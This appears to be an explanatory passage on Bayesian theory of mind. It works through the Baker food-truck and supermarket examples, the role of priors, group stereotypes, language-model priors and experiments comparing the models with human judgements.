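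In Baker and colleagues' example, a student leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his door, but a building hides the far spot, which may hold either of the other trucks or be empty. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns back, and eats at the Korean truck.

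The model generates this walk in three stages. The first is perception, in which the student sees whatever is in his line of sight. Next he updates his belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in y ∝ P(what he sees | his position, y) × old belief in y

where y is one possible arrangement of the trucks. Say he starts out thinking that the far spot has a 0.5 chance of holding the Mexican truck, a 0.25 chance of holding the Lebanese one, and a 0.25 chance of being empty. He would not see a Lebanese truck there under the first or the last arrangement, so once he sees it he is certain. (The 2011 model also allows a small chance that he fails to notice something in plain view, in which case he stays unsure.)

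The last stage is planning. Each action reduces his total by 1, and eating at a truck adds a reward that depends on how much he likes its food. Nothing is added or subtracted after he eats. He chooses by softmax, but the values he compares now take account of what he doesn't know. Suppose eating at the Korean truck straight away would leave him with 5, including the walk. Going on would leave him with 9 if he finds the Mexican truck, or 3 if he doesn't and comes back for Korean food. If he gives the Mexican truck a 0.5 chance of being there, going on is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6, which is better than 5.

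He therefore walks past food he likes to find something out, although the model includes no desire for information for its own sake. In their 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues note that this kind of curiosity results from ordinary planning. If the building had a window closer to him than its corner, the model would sometimes predict that he would look through the window first.

An observer who knows how the student plans can infer his preferences and beliefs from his route. Walking past the Korean truck shows that he would rather have something else and thinks it may be round the corner. Turning back shows that he did not want Lebanese food. So he probably likes Mexican food best and probably expected to find it, although no Mexican truck ever appears. An observer who assumed that people want whatever they walk towards could not reach this conclusion.

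### Inverting the whole chain

The 2017 paper condenses the inference into one line, for a person who looks at a situation, updates an initial belief B0 to a new belief B1, and then acts:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B1, D) × P(B1 | P, B0) × P(P | S) × P(B0, D, S)

A is the action, D is the person's desires, and S is the situation, including where the person is standing. B covers both beliefs. A P in front of a bracket means probability, while a P inside one is the percept, or what the person sees. The left-hand side is therefore the probability of a particular combination of situation, percept, beliefs and desires, given what the person did. The factors on the right-hand side, read from right to left, follow the order of events.

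P(B0, D, S) is the prior over combinations of initial belief, desires and situation. Baker and colleagues spread it roughly evenly over a grid. In the 2011 version, the reward for each truck could take seven values from −20 to 100, which makes 343 possible sets of desires, not counting differences in what the student believes.

P(P | S) gives the probability of each percept in a given situation. For the student, the model works out which area is visible from his position in every direction, so he can see a truck inside that area but not one behind the building.

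P(B1 | P, B0) is the probability of the new belief given the percept and the old belief. The student updates by Bayes' rule, so the percept and the old belief determine the new belief.

P(A | B1, D), the planning stage, is the softmax probability that a person with this belief and these desires would act as observed. Baker and colleagues chose the value of beta that best matched participants' judgements in their experiments, so their observer does not have to infer beta.

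The planning factor doesn't include the situation, because the real position of the trucks affects the student's choice only through what he believes about it. The model can therefore represent someone who acts on a false belief. The factors for perception and updating don't include desires, so nobody in this model sees or believes something because they want it to be true. A shopper who misreads other labels as tuna because he wants tuna would mislead the observer.

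To get probabilities, the observer multiplies the four factors for every possible account and divides each product by the sum of all the products. The observer can also use the same calculation to infer facts about the world that they can't see. If the student goes behind the building and doesn't come back, the observer can conclude that there is a truck there and that the student prefers it to the Korean one.

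Longer episodes need more factors. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes the probability of a goal g and a series of beliefs b as

P(g, b | actions) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) × Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

where s is the state of the world, the sum runs over all the sequences of states that might have occurred, and the product runs over the time steps. At each step the agent acts on its current belief, the world changes, and the agent updates its belief. The goal stays fixed while the beliefs change. Because the formula covers the whole episode at once, a late action can alter the observer's opinion of what the agent believed at the start.

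### Ben's can of anchovies in numbers

Ben's trip to the supermarket can be calculated by hand. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.3 to Ben wanting anchovies and 0.7 to him wanting tuna. There are two cans, one of each. He mixes them up with probability 0.1, whichever fish he wants, and otherwise reads them correctly. The fish he wants has a utility of 1 for him and the other has a utility of 0. With beta at 2, he takes the can he believes holds the fish he wants with probability 0.881, and the other with probability 0.119.

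Each of the four joint hypotheses combines a desire with a belief. The table follows them through two actions. First Ben takes the can of anchovies. Then he reads the label properly and either keeps the can or swaps it for the tuna.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that he takes the anchovies | Prior × chance | After he takes the can | If he then keeps it | If he then swaps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
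| Wants anchovies, read the cans correctly | 0.27 | 0.881 | 0.238 | 0.629 | 0.915 | 0.190 |
| Wants anchovies, mixed them up | 0.03 | 0.119 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Wants tuna, read the cans correctly | 0.63 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.039 | 0.443 |
| Wants tuna, mixed them up | 0.07 | 0.881 | 0.062 | 0.163 | 0.032 | 0.364 |

The four products add up to 0.378, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities after he takes the can. The probability that Ben wants anchovies, summed over the two hypotheses on which he does, rises from 0.30 to 0.64. This leaves a probability of 0.36 that he wants tuna. If he does want tuna, it is about equally likely that he misread the cans or that he read them correctly and took the wrong one by a slip.

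Beta limits how much the observer can learn. If it were 0, Ben would be choosing at random, and the probability that he wants anchovies would stay at 0.30. If it were so high that he always chose the option he believed was best, seeing him take the can would raise the probability to 0.79. It could go no higher because he might have misread the label and taken the wrong can.

These figures hold only if Ben trusts his eyes completely. A fully rational Ben would know that he misreads one pair of cans in ten. If he had no idea beforehand which can was which, he would be only 90 per cent sure after looking. The can that looks right to him would have an expected utility of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the gap would shrink from 1 to 0.8 and he would take the can that looks right with probability 0.83. His choice would depend a little less on what he wants, so it would be weaker evidence of what he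 wants, and the probability that he wants anchovies would rise only to 0.58.

The second action is more informative because reading the label corrects any mistake. Ben now knows that he is holding anchovies. He will keep the can with probability 0.881 if he wants anchovies and 0.119 if he wants tuna. If he keeps it, the probability that he wants anchovies rises to

(0.638 × 0.881) / (0.638 × 0.881 + 0.362 × 0.119) = 0.93

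If he swaps it, the probability that he wants tuna becomes 0.81. This is less decisive because the observer still has to count his first action, which was evidence against his wanting tuna.

Ben's swap also changes what the observer believes about the past. The probability that he mixed up the cans was 0.10 at the start and 0.17 after he took the anchovies, and it rises to 0.37 when he puts them back. But if Ben wants tuna, the swap cannot show whether he had mixed up the cans or slipped. Once he has read the label, he has the same goal and the same knowledge in either case, so he is equally likely to swap, and the odds between the two explanations don't change.

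An observer across the aisle might instead know that Ben wants anchovies but be unable to tell the two cans apart. Ben will take the anchovies if he reads the cans correctly and doesn't slip, or if he mixes them up and then slips. The total probability is 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119, or about 0.80. If each can was equally likely to hold the anchovies, the observer should be about 80% confident that Ben took the can that does.

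### Why beliefs and desires go together

An observer should infer what Ben wants and what he believes together. Inferring what he wants first would mean assuming something about his beliefs, most naturally that they are true. That leaves only two hypotheses, and when Ben takes the can, the probability that he wants anchovies rises to 0.76 instead of 0.64, because the observer counts every misreading as a sign that he likes anchovies.

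Tracking beliefs and desires separately also fails. Before Ben acts, the two are independent, since he is equally likely to mix up the cans whether he wants anchovies or tuna. Seeing him take the anchovies makes them dependent. If we then learned from his shopping list that he wants tuna, the probability that he mixed up the cans would rise from 0.17 to 0.45. If we learned instead that he wants anchovies, it would fall to about 0.01. Someone who remembered only the separate probabilities, 0.64 for wanting anchovies and 0.17 for mixing up the cans, would multiply them and get 0.11 for the probability that both are true. The correct probability is 0.009, because if both were true, Ben would almost certainly have taken the tuna.

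Joint inference, as Baker and colleagues use the term, means that a conclusion about an agent's belief affects the conclusion about the agent's desire, and vice versa. They don't claim that people hold every combination of belief and desire in mind at once. An observer might alternate, revising a guess about the desire given the current guess about the belief and then the reverse, and there are faster algorithms than listing every case.

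The student's walk shows the same link with quantities that vary continuously. With the values given above, he should go round the building only if he thinks the Mexican truck has more than a one-in-three chance of being there. If he liked Mexican food so much that finding it would leave him with 19 instead of 9, a chance of one in eight would be enough. His walk therefore rules out his having both a weak desire and a weak belief, but a strong desire can make up for a weak belief, as it did for the desperate Harold. The observer has to use a prior to decide how much of each to assume.

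Standard inverse reinforcement learning avoids this question by assuming the beliefs are known. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) suggests that theory of mind can be seen as equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning, because both infer a person's rewards from actions assumed to be optimal given the person's beliefs. This description fits the maze figures. For Ben or the student, the observer must also infer the beliefs, since they are unknown and the rewards can't be inferred without them.

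### What a detour reveals

The observer can also learn how much someone wants something by looking at what they give up to get it. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that even young children understand people this way, by assuming that others choose whatever brings the most reward relative to what they give up for it.

Suppose Ben is standing next to the tuna, and the anchovies are in another aisle. Anchovies may be worth no more to him than tuna, 1 more, or 3 more, and the observer gives each possibility a probability of one third. Beta is 2 again, and Ben knows where everything is. The table shows the observer's probabilities, rounded, after seeing what Ben does.

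| What Ben does | Likes anchovies no better | Likes them slightly better (by 1) | Likes them much better (by 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a short detour, at a cost of 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Makes a long detour, at a cost of 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Declines the short detour | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Declines the long detour | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

A long detour is much better evidence of a strong preference than a short one, which someone with a slight preference would probably make too. For refusals, the reverse is true. If Ben won't take even a few steps for anchovies, he almost certainly doesn't prefer them by much, but if he won't cross the whole shop, he may still like them slightly better. These inferences depend on walking taking effort that Ben would rather avoid. Otherwise he would lose nothing by going to the other aisle, and we couldn't infer how much he wanted the fish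 from how far he walked.

Babies seem to reason this way. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but made more effort to reach one of them. The infants expected the agent to prefer that goal, which they could not have inferred from how often it reached each one. They did so whether the extra effort came from the height, width or slope of what the agent had to cross.

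A person may also take a detour because they had something else to do on the way. Ben may have gone to the other aisle for bread. One version of Baker and colleagues' 2009 model allows a figure to visit an intermediate goal before its final one. If the figure strays one square from the shortest path, the observer can attribute it to chance, but straying ten squares would take a series of unlikely slips, so an errand becomes the better explanation. It becomes better still if the figure sets out from several different places and passes through the same spot each time.

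The observer also needs to know what the detour costs the person, which may depend on more than distance. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, consider two people who buy a burrito and take bites from the same end. They could have fetched a knife and cut it in half. The model gives each option a cost made up of physical effort and social discomfort, and calculates the discomfort as

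discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here risk measures how much the act exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets the shape of the curve (it is not a discount factor). With a risk of 4 and γ at 1, the cost of sharing bites is 0.4 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9 and 3.6 for two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1. If we know that they are colleagues, we can infer that they wanted the burrito very much or that no knife was available. If we don't know their relationship, sharing bites is evidence that they are close, but weaker evidence if they were starving or the nearest knife was far away. The 1,554 participants in the experiments drew inferences of this kind.

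The model represents the pair as a single planner with a single set of costs, which is reasonable for a couple who have often shared burritos. But if one of them would rather have had the knife and was too polite to ask, the model cannot represent that preference, and the observer will overestimate how close they are or how much they both wanted the food.

People also give things up for outcomes they don't want for their own sake. Miriam takes an hour off work to get a flu shot, although she doesn't enjoy the needle. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of such an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes, in the person's own view, to the chances of other things they care about. Suppose that having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and that she thinks the shot will cut her risk from 0.20 to 0.05. The shot is then worth (0.20 − 0.05) × 10 = 1.5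 to her, and she will probably go if she values the lost hour at less than that. An observer who sees her at the clinic, and knows roughly what an hour is worth to her, can infer that the shot is probably worth at least that much to her. To work out how much she minds the flu, the observer also needs to know how well she thinks the vaccine works.

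## What the priors contribute

The calculation for Ben assumed a 0.3 chance that he wanted anchovies and a 0.1 chance that he would mix up the cans. If two explanations predict different behaviour, priors like these make one more probable at the start, but later evidence may reverse the order. If the explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, watching Ben for longer can't help, and the priors alone determine which is more probable. Someone who sees only the final probability can't tell how much of it came from Ben's behaviour.

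### Head starts and tie-breakers

The prior on Ben's beliefs affects how much his choice reveals. If he reads the cans correctly with probability 0.9, as before, taking the anchovies raises the probability that he wants them from 0.30 to 0.64. If he reads them correctly with probability 0.99, it rises to about 0.75. At 0.5 he is guessing, so he is as likely to take the anchovies when he wants tuna as when he wants anchovies, and the probability stays at 0.30. If an observer thought Ben usually mixed up the cans, and put the figure at 0.3, the same choice would be evidence that he wanted tuna and would lower the probability to 0.19.

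The prior on his desire matters less as he keeps shopping. If his misreadings are independent from week to week, each can of anchovies he takes multiplies the odds that he wants anchovies by 0.805/0.195, or about 4.1. The two observers in the first two rows of the table start far apart and end up agreeing, but the two in the last two rows never will.

| What the observer is estimating | At the start | After one can | After three | After five |
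|---|---|---|---|---|
| That Ben wants anchovies, starting from 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| That Ben wants anchovies, starting from 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| That they are for him and not a friend, if he wants them, starting from 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same, starting from 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The friend is the difficulty. Bayes' rule gives

P(for himself | purchases) / P(for a friend | purchases) = [P(purchases | for himself) / P(purchases | for a friend)] × [P(for himself) / P(for a friend)]

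If Ben would buy the same cans either way, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the observer's prior odds don't change. After a year of receipts, one observer will still be 80 per cent sure that Ben eats the anchovies, and the other will still be 80 per cent sure that he gives them away. They will predict his next purchase equally well.

Whether further evidence can outweigh a prior depends on what else the observer assumes. Suppose Ben's mistakes are not independent, because he believes this brand of anchovies is tuna, and the observer never sees him open a can. Wanting tuna and always misreading the label then predicts the same purchases as wanting anchovies and always reading it correctly. The odds between these two explanations stay at 0.07 to 0.27, so the probability that Ben wants anchovies never exceeds 0.79. Ben would discover his mistake when he ate the fish, but people hold many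 false beliefs that their routines never correct, such as a smoker's belief that smoking does little harm.

A researcher can check how much a conclusion depends on a prior by changing the prior and repeating the calculation. If the conclusion hardly changes, it depends mostly on the evidence. If it changes one for one with the prior, as it does in the example of the friend, the evidence contributes nothing on that point.

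### Where priors come from

Many models spread the probability evenly, as Baker and colleagues did over their grid of rewards. An even spread can still favour some values over others, depending on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. An observer who lists two hypotheses, anchovies and tuna, gives anchovies a prior of 1/2. One who lists anchovies for Ben, anchovies for a friend, and tuna gives anchovies 2/3. After Ben takes one can, the first observer is 80 per cent sure that he wants anchovies and the second 89 per cent. The range of the grid matters too. Rewards for the food trucks ran from −20 to 100, so the model started with a high probability that a student likes what a given truck sells. That is reasonable for lunch but would not be for things people usually dislike, such as trips to the dentist.

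Priors can also come from the population the person belongs to. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studies a game in which a chooser picks one of two ways to allocate payoffs to themselves and a passive second player. The model's observer starts with a bell-shaped distribution for each of several motives, including self-interest, altruism, envy (a dislike of being behind) and guilt (a dislike of being ahead), and updates these distributions after every choice.

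Participants also predicted one another's choices, so the researchers could compare people's initial expectations with the choices people made. Predictors rightly expected self-interest to dominate, since choosers gave their own payoff about nine times as much weight as a stranger's. But predictors expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, when choosers in fact minded being ahead more. Even in a game this simple, people's priors about strangers can be right about one motive and wrong about another.

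Some motives in such a game can tie exactly. Suppose the value of an allocation is

self-interest × own payoff + altruism × other's payoff − envy × amount behind − guilt × amount ahead

Suppose Ann's weights on these four terms are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and Bea's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Bea is more selfish and less altruistic, but feels guiltier about being ahead and less envious when behind. An allocation of 5 to herself and 1 to the other player is worth 2.9 to each woman, and 1 to herself and 5 to the other is worth 1.3 to each. The differences cancel for every other allocation too, so no series of these games could show which of them is more altruistic. The example function that Stanley and colleagues give avoids the tie by raising each payoff and each gap to a power. Any power other than 1 makes Ann and Bea choose differently in some games, so the observer's ability to separate altruism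 from guilt depends on the exact shape of the function.

Context supplies priors too. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), people who looked at maps before anyone had moved already favoured reachable goals, and easier goals over harder ones. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* similarly makes each goal's prior inversely proportional to the number of steps needed to reach it, so a goal two steps away starts with five times the probability of one ten steps away. This is a sensible way to guess where someone is heading but a worse guide to what they value, since Ben may reach for the nearest tin while preferring the one in the next aisle.

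The obvious starting point for inferring another person's beliefs is the observer's own view of the world. Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, describes seeing Sally sip from a coffee cup and spit out leftover wine. We infer that she didn't know about the wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound or that she is standing up. He suggests that people do this by assuming that others' beliefs are roughly the same as their own, then looking for the differences that matter. The assumption saves a lot of work, but it will mislead an observer who is wrong about something the other person is right about.

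Jara-Ettinger also argues that observers need strong priors about desires. Someone who goes out for coffee may want the drink or the company of friends, and may skip a better café because of a meeting. The walk takes time and effort, and the coffee costs money. The person's actions alone do not reveal how many rewards and costs are involved. An observer therefore needs inductive biases, which are prior assumptions about what people generally want, what tends to matter in a given setting and what this particular person cares about. The argument convincingly shows that an observer needs some such assumptions, but not that the ones people use are true.

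Strong assumptions are most useful when data are scarce. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review contests to predict how people choose between gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built on psychological theory tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won, and with about 10,000, an unconstrained neural network outperformed every existing psychological theory. But these contests scored only predictions. Ten thousand more receipts would improve a forecast of Ben's shopping without settling the question about the friend.

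An observer can also learn a prior for one person by watching that person repeatedly. In a hierarchical model, a person's goal on each occasion depends on their lasting tastes, and those tastes also have a prior. Suppose an agent can reach for a blue object or a red one, and the observer at first considers every strength of preference equally likely. If the agent reaches for blue eight times out of eight, the observer should expect blue next time with probability (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9. An observer who began fairly sure that agents have no strong preferences might replace the 1 and the 2 with 10 and 20, which gives a probability of only 0.64.

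Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested a model of this kind on animated scenes based on infant experiments. After eight trials that established an agent's preference, the model had to judge which of two further scenes was more plausible. It was right 99.7 per cent of the time, while the best of three neural networks scored 48.3 per cent. It also tracked each agent's preferences separately. The scenes suited the model because they involved the kind of stable preferences and efficient movement that the researchers had built into it.

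### What children assume

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, tested whether children consider what else someone could have chosen. Three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one kind, such as red discs, from a box in which that kind made up 100, 50 or 18 per cent of the toys. The children then picked a toy for the puppet from three, one of which was the kind it had taken. Over two rounds, they picked that kind an average of 0.96 times in the 100 per cent condition, 1.29 times in the 50 per cent condition and 1.67 times in the 18 per cent condition. Guessing would give an average of 0.67.

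Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain this pattern with Bayes' rule. A puppet with no preference would be certain to draw five red discs from the first box, but would do so about once in 32 tries from the second and once in 5,300 from the third. The first box is like the case where Ben reads labels at chance, because in both cases the choice is equally likely whatever the chooser prefers. With the first box, children still chose the disc slightly more often than guessing would predict, though the difference was not statistically significant. The children may have assumed that Squirrel was free to take nothing, and the model fitted better once the researchers added that option.

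The same paper models a prior that children seem to outgrow. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked the child for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5 per cent of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues propose that the younger children assume everyone has the same tastes. In a family that mostly likes the same foods, a child would need to see many meals to learn that people's tastes differ. Their simulation came closer to the children's offers when it gave shared tastes a prior of 0.9 instead of 0.5. But they tried 0.9 after the even prior had predicted a trend that the children's results didn't show, and they chose the simulated family's preferences themselves. The fit therefore shows only that such a prior could explain the change between 14 and 18 months.

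Ma and Xu provide better support, as they varied the evidence and kept the age the same. They showed 16-month-olds an actor who picked a boring toy six times. When exciting toys had outnumbered boring ones, the infants later offered the actor a boring toy in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when only boring toys had been available.

Both lines of research are open to some doubt. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) note that in later studies, even older toddlers' success at understanding other people's tastes was fragile. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, three- and four-year-olds failed to use the proportions in two boxes to choose the more promising sample. The task was different, but the result raises the possibility that the children who watched Squirrel noticed that the discs were rare without working out any probabilities.

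### Groups and stereotypes

Knowing someone's group can also supply a prior. Vélez and Gweon (2020), in *Preschoolers use minimal statistical information about social groups to infer the preferences*, showed children and adults cartoon creatures from a red team and a blue team choosing between two fruits. After seeing four members of each team choose, participants guessed which fruit a newcomer to one of the teams would like. If all four teammates chose the same fruit, an observer who began with no idea of the team's tastes should expect the newcomer to like it with probability (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.83. When one team was unanimous and the other was divided, 38 of 46 adults (83 per cent) guessed that a newcomer to the unanimous team shared its taste. Only 8 of 15 children did, compared with 15 of 17 when both teams were unanimous. The children may have learned from the divided team that teams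 in general are a poor guide to taste.

Before they reach school, children have some ideas about which groups matter. Shutts, Roben and Spelke (2013), in *Children's Use of Social Categories in Thinking About People and Social Relationships*, found that White American three-year-olds used gender, but not race, to judge which other children shared their preferences.

One objection is that priors import the observer's culture and stereotypes, and it has force even when the observer's figures are accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of shoppers from one region prefer anchovies to tuna, but only 10 per cent from another do. If a shopper from the first region takes one can of anchovies, the observer becomes 86 per cent sure that the shopper prefers them. For a shopper from the second region, the observer is only 31 per cent sure after one can and 89 per cent sure after three. Using the regional figures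 will reduce the observer's errors overall, but the remaining errors will fall mostly on people whose preferences are unusual for their region.

Those shoppers can correct the observer by continuing to shop, but not if the stereotype concerns their motives. An observer who assumes that people from the second region buy anchovies only for visitors can watch one of them buy a hundred cans and still hold that assumption.

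*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which tests AI models that process speech, defines harmful stereotyping as using associations with a group to draw unwarranted inferences about its members. Accurate figures about the group seem necessary for an inference to be warranted, but they are not sufficient. The person's own behaviour should also be able to outweigh them, which it can never do when the prior is a tie-breaker.

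### Priors from language models

Nobody can write by hand a prior over everything a person might want, so some recent systems use language models. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes and estimated the probability of each. The main results use a uniform prior instead of those estimates, so they mostly test the hypotheses and the model's likelihoods. But a list of hypotheses is also a kind of prior, because anything missing from it has a probability of zero.

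One of the paper's examples concerns Alice, a simulated office worker whose colleague wants to book a restaurant for her birthday. In four scenes, Alice acted on her real tastes only once, when she chose Thai food. The system ended with a probability of 0.189 that she loved Thai food and 0.185 that she loved Indian food. Both were among the tastes the researchers had given her, so this counted as a success. But she had never chosen Indian food, so the near-tie must come in large part from the language model's associations between tastes. Some hypotheses also linked her tastes to her origins, such as one in which her family came from Greece. The researchers warn that language models may propose stereotypical hypotheses.

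*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to list the possible goals, beliefs and rewards for each scene, then weights them equally. This prevents the language model from giving one listed goal more weight than another, but the model still determines what is on the list.

In robotics, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had a language model supply the preferences themselves, by writing a reward function that served as the starting point for learning. On one set of simulated tasks, this was the best of three starting points. On another, which involved walking, the function combined sensible quantities in a way that rewarded the robot for not walking. Training had to use data to cancel part of this mistaken prior before it could make progress, and it was slower than when it started from a crude reward for keeping the torso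 upright.

A language model's prior is not neutral just because the prompt does not mention a person's group. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the GPT models of the time tended to answer like people from Western cultures unless the prompt specified another culture. Naming a culture often reduced the bias, but for 19 to 29 per cent of countries and territories it had no benefit or made the bias worse.

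Models are also inconsistent at identifying which group a user belongs to. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports how often three models identified Black users as Black when asked to infer their race. GPT-5.2 did so 99.3 per cent of the time when users stated their race, 9.7 per cent when the only cue was dialect, and between 8.6 and 35.6 per cent when the only cue was a name. If a system chose its priors from such guesses, it could treat two people with the same background and shopping habits differently because of their names.

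*DAIQ* (2025) warns that guesses like these can become hidden profiles that users cannot inspect or correct, and recommends that models not make them. That would remove one source of error, but the system would still need some prior about what the user wants, and a default drawn from Western answers would suit some users much better than others.

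## Tests against human judgement

Researchers have mostly tested Bayesian theory of mind by showing people an animated figure, asking what it wants and believes, and comparing the answers with the model's. This comparison shows whether the model draws the same conclusions as human observers, but not whether those conclusions are true of the person observed.

### The food-truck experiment

In the best-known test, from 2011, Baker and colleagues showed participants a short animation of the student who walks past the Korean food truck, finds the Lebanese one in the far parking spot behind a building, and turns back. The participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had wrongly believed when he set out that the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. The model's inferences were the same.

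The researchers made 78 animations by varying the student's starting point and route, the shape of the building and the number of trucks. They shaded whatever the student couldn't see. After each animation, participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

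Participants drew weaker conclusions when the evidence was weaker. If the student went straight to the Korean truck, they inferred only that he probably liked it more than the others. If he looked behind the building, found the spot empty and came back, they inferred that he had hoped for something else, but they rated Mexican and Lebanese food about equally. His walk gave no evidence for one over the other, and the model also rated them about equally.

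The researchers measured agreement by the correlation between the model's ratings and the participants' average ratings, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In the 2011 study, the correlation was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer because actions are less direct evidence of them. For example, reaching for a glass shows that someone wants a drink more clearly than any movement shows what she thinks is in the glass.

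A high correlation doesn't mean that the numbers match. A model that gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 where people gave 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would correlate perfectly with their judgements.

### What simpler models miss

Baker and colleagues removed parts of the full model to see whether simpler ones would do worse. In one simpler model, the student knows where every truck is. In another, his initial belief never changes, whatever he sees. In 2017 they added a model in which walking takes no effort, and a "motion heuristic" that doesn't represent a mind. The heuristic uses rules of thumb such as "he is heading for that spot, so he wants what is there", with weights fitted to the participants' ratings. The table gives each model's correlation with human judgement. Its last column comes from a second experiment, about food carts.

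| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 | Cart locations, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian theory of mind | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows the truth | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Student never updates his belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Walking costs nothing | not tested | not tested | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
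| Motion heuristic | not tested | not tested | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model in which the student knows the truth can't explain why he would walk to a truck he doesn't want and back again. It predicts participants' judgements of his desires moderately well, because people often head for what they like. It fails completely to predict their judgements of his beliefs, which shows that participants didn't just assume he knew what they knew. The model in which walking takes no effort can't infer his beliefs either, because a detour is then no sign that he expected to find anything.

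The motion heuristic is a more serious alternative. It predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78, although its predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation within each. Even so, the belief ratings alone give little reason to think that participants were reasoning about a mind. The desire ratings are better evidence, since the heuristic did worst of all on them.

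### Inferring what someone has seen

The second experiment in the 2017 paper had 176 participants, recruited online. They saw the path a man took while looking for lunch among three food carts, but not the carts. They had to work out where each cart was, knowing that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed.

In one example, he can see the north spot from the entrance. He walks on until he can see the west spot, then goes back and eats at the north cart. If the Afghan cart had been in the north and open, he would have eaten there straight away. If he had seen the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to look for the Afghan cart in the east. So the Burmese cart is probably in the north, and the Afghan cart in the west but closed. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which matched the model's prediction.

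Participants were less sure about a longer path, in which he looks north, west and east before returning to the west. He may have passed the Burmese cart in the west, found the Afghan one closed and come back, or he may have found both of his favourites closed and settled for Colombian food. The model's inferences were similarly uncertain. Across 19 paths, with six possible arrangements to rate for each, the model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.91. The motion heuristic's correlation was 0.61, even though it had 48 fitted weights.

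This is the stronger of the two experiments, because the sample is larger and the rules of thumb clearly fail. But participants knew from the instructions what the man preferred and that he would keep searching until he found the best open cart, so they didn't have to decide what he wanted or whether he was acting sensibly. The result shows that people can infer what someone has seen when they already know what he wants, which is easier than inferring both together.

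### How strong the evidence is

The desire and belief results published in 2017 are probably a new analysis of the ratings from the 2011 paper, not a replication. Both papers report 17 volunteers from MIT, six female and eleven male, leave out one man who misunderstood the instructions, and start from 78 scenarios.

The researchers used different sets of trials in the two analyses. In 2011 they analysed only 54 of the 78 trials, leaving out those that stopped when the student first saw the far spot, because many participants had found them confusing. In 2017 they restored these trials and dropped five others, in which the student took the long way round the building even though the other way was shorter whatever he wanted or believed. The correlations hardly changed, so they don't seem to depend on which trials the researchers kept.

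Dropping those five paths still matters. They had produced most of the largest disagreements between the model and the participants in 2011. Real people take pointless detours, and an observer has to make something of them. The 73 scenarios that remain test the model only on students who behave sensibly. (Other researchers have used stories about a donut store to test how people judge someone who gives in to temptation.)

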